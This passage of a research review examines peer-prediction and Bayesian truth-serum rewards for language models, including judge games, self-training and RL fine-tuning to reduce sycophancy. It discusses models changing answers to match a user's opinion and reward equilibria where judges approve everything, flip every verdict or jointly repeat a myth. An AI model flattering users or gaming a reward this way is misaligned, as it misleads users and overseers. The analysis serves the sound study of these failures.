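- The forecasts should come from coherent beliefs, but a model's stated confidence is just more sampled text.

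Every variant reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32% relative to majority voting. Liu therefore recommends the method for estimating uncertainty but not for choosing answers.

The models weren't trained on their scores, so the experiment tests the truth serum as a voting formula but doesn't test its incentives. Other formulas may do better. Correlations between models' answers do less damage when the organiser measures them instead of assuming they don't exist. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates these correlations across many questions, without knowing the correct answers, and uses them to combine votes. It proves that its rule has an advantage over majority voting.

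### Judges that pay one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used peer prediction to reward language models in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model answers questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The judges receive Kong's determinant-based reward, which compares their verdicts across a batch of questions. An algorithm then adjusts the probabilities of each judge's verdicts to increase its reward, without changing the model's weights. After ten rounds, the judges decide by majority vote whether each answer is correct.

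The table gives the accuracy of the best judge on its own, the best existing method the researchers tried, and the game:

| Benchmark | Best single judge | Best existing method | Peer elicitation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

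The gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial even over the best judge. On GPQA, every method scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The comparison also lacks a version that rewards the three judges for simple agreement, so it doesn't show how much the determinant contributed. On MMLU, the judges started at 42% to 63% accuracy and all finished at 68% or 69%, which might happen under any rule that made their verdicts converge.

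Chen and colleagues prove that the judges converge to a unique truthful equilibrium if they are restricted to policies close to a truthful starting policy. Without that restriction, approving everything and flipping every verdict are also equilibria. The proof therefore shows that judges who start near the truth stay there, but it doesn't show how to get them there.

It also assumes that the judges' observations are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the judges separately. Separate runs prevent copying, but two models that learned the same myth will still make the same mistake. Two of the three judges and the model whose answers they judged were built on Qwen models.

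### Training on a shared conversation

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, change the weights themselves. Three small models answer a maths problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier answer gets a score r for how much it raises the probability of the reference, according to the model that wrote it. Every model then trains on its own answer. For all but the last model, the strength of this training is

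weight = 1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

An answer with a score of 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with a score of −3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting answers that don't fit the reference. But training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, so their formula most strongly reinforces the answers that predict the reference worst, which is the reverse of what a peer-prediction reward does.

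Accuracy nevertheless rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three maths benchmarks. The method also beat fine-tuning on majority answers by about 2 to 3 points on average. The gains may come from training on answers that a model wrote after reading its peers' work. No baseline kept the conversation and removed only the peer-prediction weights, so the score's contribution is unknown. The models also practised on questions from the benchmarks later used to test them, though without the answers.

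The theory behind the method assumes that the group's evaluation can start out stronger than any member's and never gets worse. A simple vote among the three models didn't meet the first condition. Before training, the vote was right 25.8% of the time on the MATH problems, while the best model alone was right 32.6% of the time. The last answer in a conversation may be better than a vote, but discussion can also spread errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims, and that who talked to whom had little effect on a group's conclusion.

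### Copies of one model

Kong and Schoenebeck's point that relabelling takes extreme coordination doesn't apply to copies of one model. They have the same weights, so if one reverses its answers or repeats a popular myth, the others usually will too. Training also changes all the copies together, and an equilibrium doesn't rule out gains from joint changes.

A shared myth is the more likely problem because it can arise even when every copy is honest. Suppose two copies sincerely give the same false answer, and the expert's probability for that answer rises from 0.05 to 0.90 after it sees one copy's response. The score is log 18, or 2.89. On a hard question that the copies often but not always answer correctly, the expert's probability for the correct answer might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for a score of 1.10. The myth scores higher because the copies agree on it more reliably. A weak expert makes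 this worse if it wouldn't have guessed the myth, although being weak helped it against a lone deceiver.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested the extreme case, where all the reporters are samples from one model. The model is given a true/false question with a user's opinion and produces 64 responses, each containing an answer and a forecast of how many people would answer "true". Each response is rewarded with its Bayesian truth serum score. If the forecasts allow for people following the user, sycophantic answers aren't more common than forecast, so they score lower.

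With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy on prompts with that opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers reduced sycophancy by about as much. On the same questions, three of the four other models showed no significant improvement. The fourth, Phi-3, improved at first but then collapsed onto a single answer, and the researchers used the correct answers to choose an earlier version.

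Mytsyk and colleagues prove that reversing every answer gets the same reward as answering honestly. They do not expect training to drift toward reversal, because a model that starts out mostly honest would first have to pass through mixtures of honest and reversed answers, which get a lower reward. This is a good reason to worry less about relabelling in a model that already uses "true" and "false" normally, but it does not protect against myths. The samples are independent given the model's belief, and the researchers acknowledge that if that belief is wrong, the reward would preserve the error.

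Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison of rewards also fits the theory poorly. Robust Bayesian truth serum makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, but training on it raised sycophancy by 11 percentage points, an increase that could be noise. The peer truth serum has a weaker guarantee, yet it reduced sycophancy by 15 points. Rewarding only the forecasts, and not the answers, reduced it by 14 points. They suspect that giving larger rewards for rarer answers is what matters, though this wouldn't explain the forecast-only result. They ran each experiment once, with 100 test questions, so the ranking could change with more runs.
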